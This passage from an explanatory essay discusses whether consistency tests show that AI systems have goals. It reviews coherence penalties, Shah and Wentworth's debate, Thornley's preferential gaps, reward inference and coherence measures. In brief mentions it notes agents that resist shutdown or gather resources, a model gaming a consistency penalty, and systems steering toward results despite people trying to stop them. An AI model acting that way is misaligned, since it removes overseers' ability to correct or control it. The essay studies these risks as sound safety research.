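*Revealed Rationality* proposes using such tests in training as well as evaluation. A computer generates choice problems, the model answers them, and a formula converts any inconsistency into a penalty. Nobody has to supply correct answers, because the test compares the model's answers only with each other. For budget problems, the penalty is 1 minus the efficiency index. If the computer draws the prices at random from a continuous range, exact ties almost never occur, so a zero penalty means the choices satisfy GARP.

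A second penalty applies to probabilities. Suppose a model gives a 60 percent probability of rain and a 50 percent probability of no rain. Someone who bet against both at the model's odds, with half a dollar staked on each, would gain 5 cents whatever the weather. The penalty is the largest guaranteed gain per dollar of stakes, and it is zero exactly when the probabilities are consistent.

The third test combines beliefs and preferences. It uses a theorem by Echenique and Saito (2015) about people who maximize expected utility and are not risk-seeking. Suppose a model can buy tickets that pay $1 if it rains and others that pay $1 if it stays dry.

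| Budget | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | Rain tickets bought | Dry tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $2 | $1 | 2 | 1 |
| $50 | $1 | $2 | 10 | 20 |

These purchases satisfy GARP, because the model could not have afforded the second bundle the first time. But they don't fit a single belief about the weather. Someone who buys more rain tickets than dry ones when rain tickets cost twice as much must think rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather. By the same reasoning, the second purchase implies that dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain. As of August 2026, nobody seems to have tried this test on language models.

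There is some evidence that training can make models more consistent. *Revealed Rationality* mentions several studies in which training improved how models handle probabilities. In a related study, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) trained a forecasting model on artificial purchases that satisfy GARP, and it became substantially better at predicting what real consumers buy.

A model could reduce the budget penalty to zero by always splitting its budget evenly. *Revealed Rationality* presents the penalties as an addition to other training signals, which would have to discourage such shortcuts. Training also changes what a later test can show. If developers train a model on thousands of grocery budgets, a high score on another grocery budget mainly confirms that the training worked. To find out whether the model has become more consistent in general, they would have to test it on kinds of problems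 left out of the training.

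## Does passing a test show that a system has a goal?

Passing a test shows that some reward of the allowed form fits the choices we observed. When people say a system has a goal, they usually also mean that it will keep heading for the same result when something gets in its way. A rock doesn't do this, but a reward for staying put fits its behavior perfectly.

### If some reward fits every system

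Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, published a well-known version of this objection in 2018. For any agent, he defines a utility function that rewards whatever that agent does after each history, so every agent maximizes some utility function. One of his examples, a robot that constantly twitches, counts as a perfect maximizer, although it is hard to see the robot as wanting anything.

Shah was responding to the argument that a very intelligent AI system will avoid inconsistent choices, so it will look to us like a utility maximizer. According to this argument, utility maximizers pursue goals, and so they gather resources and resist shutdown. Shah accepts that the system will look like a maximizer, but the twitching robot does too, so looking like one doesn't show that a system has goals. He points out that in a world without chance, the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms require little more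 than transitivity, which seems too weak to imply that a machine will take over the world.

He still thinks people will probably build AI systems that pursue goals, but he bases this on what people want from machines, not on a theorem. He also expects a system to pursue a goal if its designers wrote a utility function into it, because they could only write down a fairly simple one. So facts about how a system works may support a conclusion that its behavior alone doesn't.

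Wentworth replies that the objection works only if we don't say what the utility is about. He and Lorell argued that if only the final state counts, some policies fit only a utility that values every such state equally. He compares this to electric fields, where every field can come from some arrangement of charges, but only certain fields are possible in a region known to contain no charges. Similarly, he expects a goal about the distant future to restrict what an agent does now.

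Shah and Wentworth disagree less than they seem to. In Wentworth's example, a bacterium swims in search of food, and we can say which resources are limited and then check whether it uses them efficiently. Shah agrees that the hypothesis has content in such cases, and also when we know what a system would do in situations it hasn't faced. He objects to arguing from intelligence alone. Wentworth complains that many readers concluded that the hypothesis almost never has content.

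Another reply is that training will remove strange preferences. If developers grade an AI system on results, a system that runs in circles gets low grades, even if some reward for running in circles fits its behavior. This is a good reason to expect the trained system to care about results, but it depends on how the developers train it.

### Caring about how things are done

When we fix what the utility is about, we make an assumption about the agent that may be false. Steven Byrnes's *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021) describes a restaurant customer who repeatedly pays a cent to swap one pizza for another and keeps returning to the one they started with. If the customer cares only about which pizza they end up eating, they are wasting money. But they may not care about pizza at all and may just enjoy making the waiter run back and forth, in which case they are getting what they want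 for a few cents.

Byrnes adds that an agent can care about both the final state and what happens on the way there. Someone may want to get out of debt and to act honorably while doing it. He sketches an AI system that scores each plan on whether it will lead to many paperclips and on whether humans will remain in control. The second score can't be a ranking of final states, because a system that cared only about humans being in control at the end could take control now and hand it back later.

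Mixed motives like these can make a test of final states misleading. Suppose an agent in the ring has one step left. It values ending in room 2 at 1, ending anywhere else at 0, and taking a clockwise step at 2. It goes clockwise from every room, so an observer who assumes that only the final room matters will conclude that it values all three rooms equally. If it valued a clockwise step at only 0.5, it would turn back from room 3 to reach room 2 and pass the test.

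An experimenter could separate the two motives by paying the agent to go anticlockwise and raising the payment until it does.

| Starting room | Clockwise leads to | Anticlockwise leads to | Payment at which the agent is indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Room 3 | Room 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Room 1 | Room 2 | 1 |

The average payment, 2, is the value of a clockwise step, because the values of the rooms cancel around the ring. The payments differ because the rooms differ in value. An agent that cared only about direction would need the same payment everywhere. This reasoning holds if the payment adds to the agent's other rewards without changing them.

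### Do inconsistent agents lose anything?

Some authors go further and argue that inconsistent agents lose out, so a capable agent will learn to be consistent. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, argues that the theorems they usually cite don't prove this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives conditions under which expected utility can represent an agent's preferences, but it doesn't show what happens to agents who violate its axioms. The same is true of Savage's theorem, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. The complete class theorem does cover agents who choose a plan when another would do better in some circumstances and worse in none, but it assumes from the start that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

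Thornley doubts the completeness axiom most. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, they would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. But they may still have no preference after we add the dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

A money pump is supposed to show that such gaps are costly. We first offer this person the egg plus a dollar. They might decline, because they don't prefer it to the album. We then offer a choice between the album and the egg alone, and they might take the egg, because they don't prefer the album to the egg. They would end up with the egg but without the dollar they could have had.

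Thornley replies that they can easily avoid this by never choosing something worse than an option they have already turned down. If they have declined the egg plus a dollar, they take the album rather than the egg. This doesn't go against their preferences, because they don't prefer the egg to the album. He proves that the rule is safe more generally, assuming that the agent's strict preferences are transitive and that it can foresee the offers and its own later choices.

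Thornley's argument does not undermine tests of behavior, because they measure whether a reward fits the agent's choices, not whether the agent would lose anything by failing. But it weakens the prediction that capable agents will pass. Suppose the same person chooses the album over the egg plus a dollar on Monday, and the egg over the album in an unrelated choice on Friday. If the dollar has any value to them, no fixed values fit both choices, so they fail the test even though they did not act against any preference on either day.

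This person's rule also depends on memory. After declining the egg plus a dollar, they always take the album over the egg, but at other times they may take either. An observer whose list of states includes only the present offer would see different choices in the same state. A small bonus would break an exact tie, but only a bonus large enough to create a real preference would settle this person's choice.

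### One policy, many planners

So far, a reward has "fit" a behavior if the behavior is optimal under it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, do not assume optimality. They describe an agent by a pair (p,R), where R is a reward and p is a planner that turns any reward into a policy. The pair fits an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

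Any reward can now explain any policy π, because some planner produces π from that reward. The table gives four explanations for the agent that always goes clockwise around the ring.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each clockwise step |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each clockwise step |
| Goes clockwise whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |
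| Plans ahead, but believes that the two doors of room 3 are the other way around | 1 for being in room 2 |

The last agent has a steady goal, which is to be in room 2. It goes clockwise from room 1 because that leads to room 2. It leaves room 2 clockwise because it thinks both exits are equally good, and it goes clockwise from room 3 because it thinks that door leads back to room 2. It fails the test for state-only rewards only because it is wrong about where two doors lead. If it were corrected, it would go counterclockwise from room 3, and a reward for room 2 would make its choices optimal.

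We might hope to choose among the pairs by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They argue in two steps that this doesn't help:

- Any program that produces a pair can produce the policy with a little extra code, by applying the planner to the reward. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy.
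- Given the policy, a little extra code produces each of the first three pairs in the table. So these pairs are about as simple as any pair could be.

The argument assumes a programming language in which the extra code is short. Someone could design a language specifically to give any chosen pair a very short program.

Simplicity also can't distinguish a reward from its opposite. If a planner p with reward R fits the behavior, so does a planner that reverses the sign of any reward and then applies p, with reward −R. The second pair takes only a few more symbols to describe. Maximizing R and minimizing −R produce identical behavior in every environment, so the two pairs make the same predictions, but anyone who wants to help the agent get what it wants needs to know which reward is right.

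Two bits of information would be enough to exclude the first three explanations, which may seem too silly to matter, but other pairs almost as silly would remain. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that for human behavior, any sensible pair is much more complex than these, because it must specify our biases in detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair must specify the size of the effect in each case and treat it as a mistake rather than a taste.

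They offer this last part as a conjecture. Critics have replied that a sensible pair might be the shortest way to produce human behavior. Our actions come from brains that have something like goals and planning methods, so a short program for the actions might have to include both. The sensible pair would then be about as simple as the silly ones, but simplicity still would not clearly separate it from them or from its own opposite.

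Observing the agent in more environments doesn't solve the problem either, because an odd enough planner can fit whatever the agent does there. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions about which rewards are plausible and what counts as reasonable planning, and that we can't infer these from behavior alone. They think people already share such assumptions, since we often agree about what another person wants and where that person went wrong.

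### Measuring the degree of coherence

Instead of asking whether any reward fits a policy, we could ask how easily rewards lead to it. Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024), in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, compare two ways of generating a policy. One draws a reward for each transition at random, uniformly between −1 and 1, and then picks an optimal policy for those rewards. The other simply picks a policy at random. The coherence of a policy π is

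C(π) = P(π | random reward, then optimization) / P(π | random choice of policy).

A policy with a coherence above 1 is more likely to come from optimizing a random reward than from a random choice. We can calculate this exactly for two rooms with the actions "stay" and "leave".

| Left room | Right room | Discount factor 0 | Discount factor 0.9 | State-only reward, discount factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
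| Stay | Leave | 1 | 1.36 | 2 |
| Leave | Stay | 1 | 1.36 | 2 |
| Leave | Leave | 1 | 1.17 | 0 |
| Stay | Stay | 1 | 0.12 | 0 |

If the agent ignores the future, all four policies are equally likely under random rewards, so the measure can't distinguish between them. With a discount factor of 0.9, the policy of staying in whichever room the agent is in becomes very unlikely, because it is optimal only if staying is about equally rewarding in each room. Otherwise the agent should walk to the better room and stay there.

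Even the highest value in the fourth column is weak evidence of optimization. If we initially thought optimization and random choice were equally likely, a coherence of 1.36 would raise the probability of optimization from 50 to 58 percent.

Xu, Ngo and Soto studied environments with ten states and four actions, which have about a million deterministic policies each. Any given policy is optimal for very few rewards, so drawing rewards and counting how often it is optimal would take far too long. They trained a classifier instead. If half of its training policies come from each method, and it gives a probability q that a policy came from a reward, the policy's coherence is q/(1 − q).

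They generated 10,000 environments in which moves never fail and every state has an action that keeps the agent there. For half of them they computed an optimal policy, and for the other half they picked a policy at random. Here they used sparser rewards, drawing the number of rewarded transitions at random and setting the reward for the rest to zero. The classifier received features of each policy but not the rewards.

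The most useful feature was the number of states in which the policy stays put, followed by the number of onward moves available from the states it reaches, and then how long it takes to settle into a loop. Optimal policies tended to stay put in fewer states and to pass through states with more onward moves. This fits the two-room example, where the most coherent policies stay in one room and leave the other. Combining features raised accuracy by only one to four percentage points, and a small neural network did no better than a simple logistic model.

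The method had trouble in less orderly environments. When Xu, Ngo and Soto drew the transition probabilities at random and found the optimal policies for many random rewards, those policies were spread almost evenly, and the most common one appeared at most three times. An optimal policy in such an environment looks much like a random one. Their classifiers also failed to distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for rewards on every transition.

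One commenter on the essay suggested a more direct test for long-term goals, which allows no reward along the way. An agent fails this test if it leaves each of two rooms when it could have stayed, because its choices imply that each room is better than the other. In the table, that policy has a coherence of 1.17 when the reward can depend on the move. Unless we restrict the rewards we draw, the measure therefore counts some behavior as coherent even though no long-term goal explains it.

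One commenter suggested counting contradictions in the agent's behavior. An observer would check whether the agent takes the shortest path to each place where it ends up, how much farther it will go for one place than another, and whether these choices give a consistent ranking of all the places. The test could allow some contradictions, so its result would also be a matter of degree.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to extend the idea to a language model, Llama-2-7B. They trained versions of it on math problems, grading either every token (a word or piece of a word) or only one or ten random tokens in each text. They treat grading fewer tokens as similar to giving a sparser reward. A classifier could use the models' internal activity to tell these versions apart, even after training on a different set of math problems. But all the versions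 learned to predict text, so the classifier may have detected a trace of the training method that has little to do with goals.

### Reading a pass, a fail or a narrow pass

Passing a test is better evidence of what a system will do than of what is inside it. If a reward inferred from some of an agent's choices correctly predicts many others in new environments, we have good reason to expect it to predict the next ones. But the system could still be a long table of instructions that represents no goal. This may not matter much for safety. Xu, Ngo and Soto point out that a system that reliably steers toward some result, even when people try to stop it, could be dangerous whether or not it represents that result internally.

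Failing the test rules out exact maximization of any non-trivial reward of the form we tested, given our list of states, but the system may still have a goal. The agent that was wrong about room 3 had one, and so did the agent that wanted to end in room 2 but cared more about walking clockwise. We can look for a hidden goal by correcting the agent's beliefs or giving it more time to plan. If the contradictions then disappear and the same reward fits its choices in several environments, a planning problem is the better explanation.

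A system passes the test narrowly when only a few of the allowed rewards fit its behavior. For example, staying put in both rooms is strictly optimal under a reward for staying, but only 3 percent of random rewards make it optimal, while a randomly chosen policy produces it 25 percent of the time. Without further information, random choice explains the behavior better, by more than eight to one. If we knew that walking between the rooms was exhausting, a reward for staying put would be natural, and the same behavior would be good evidence for it.
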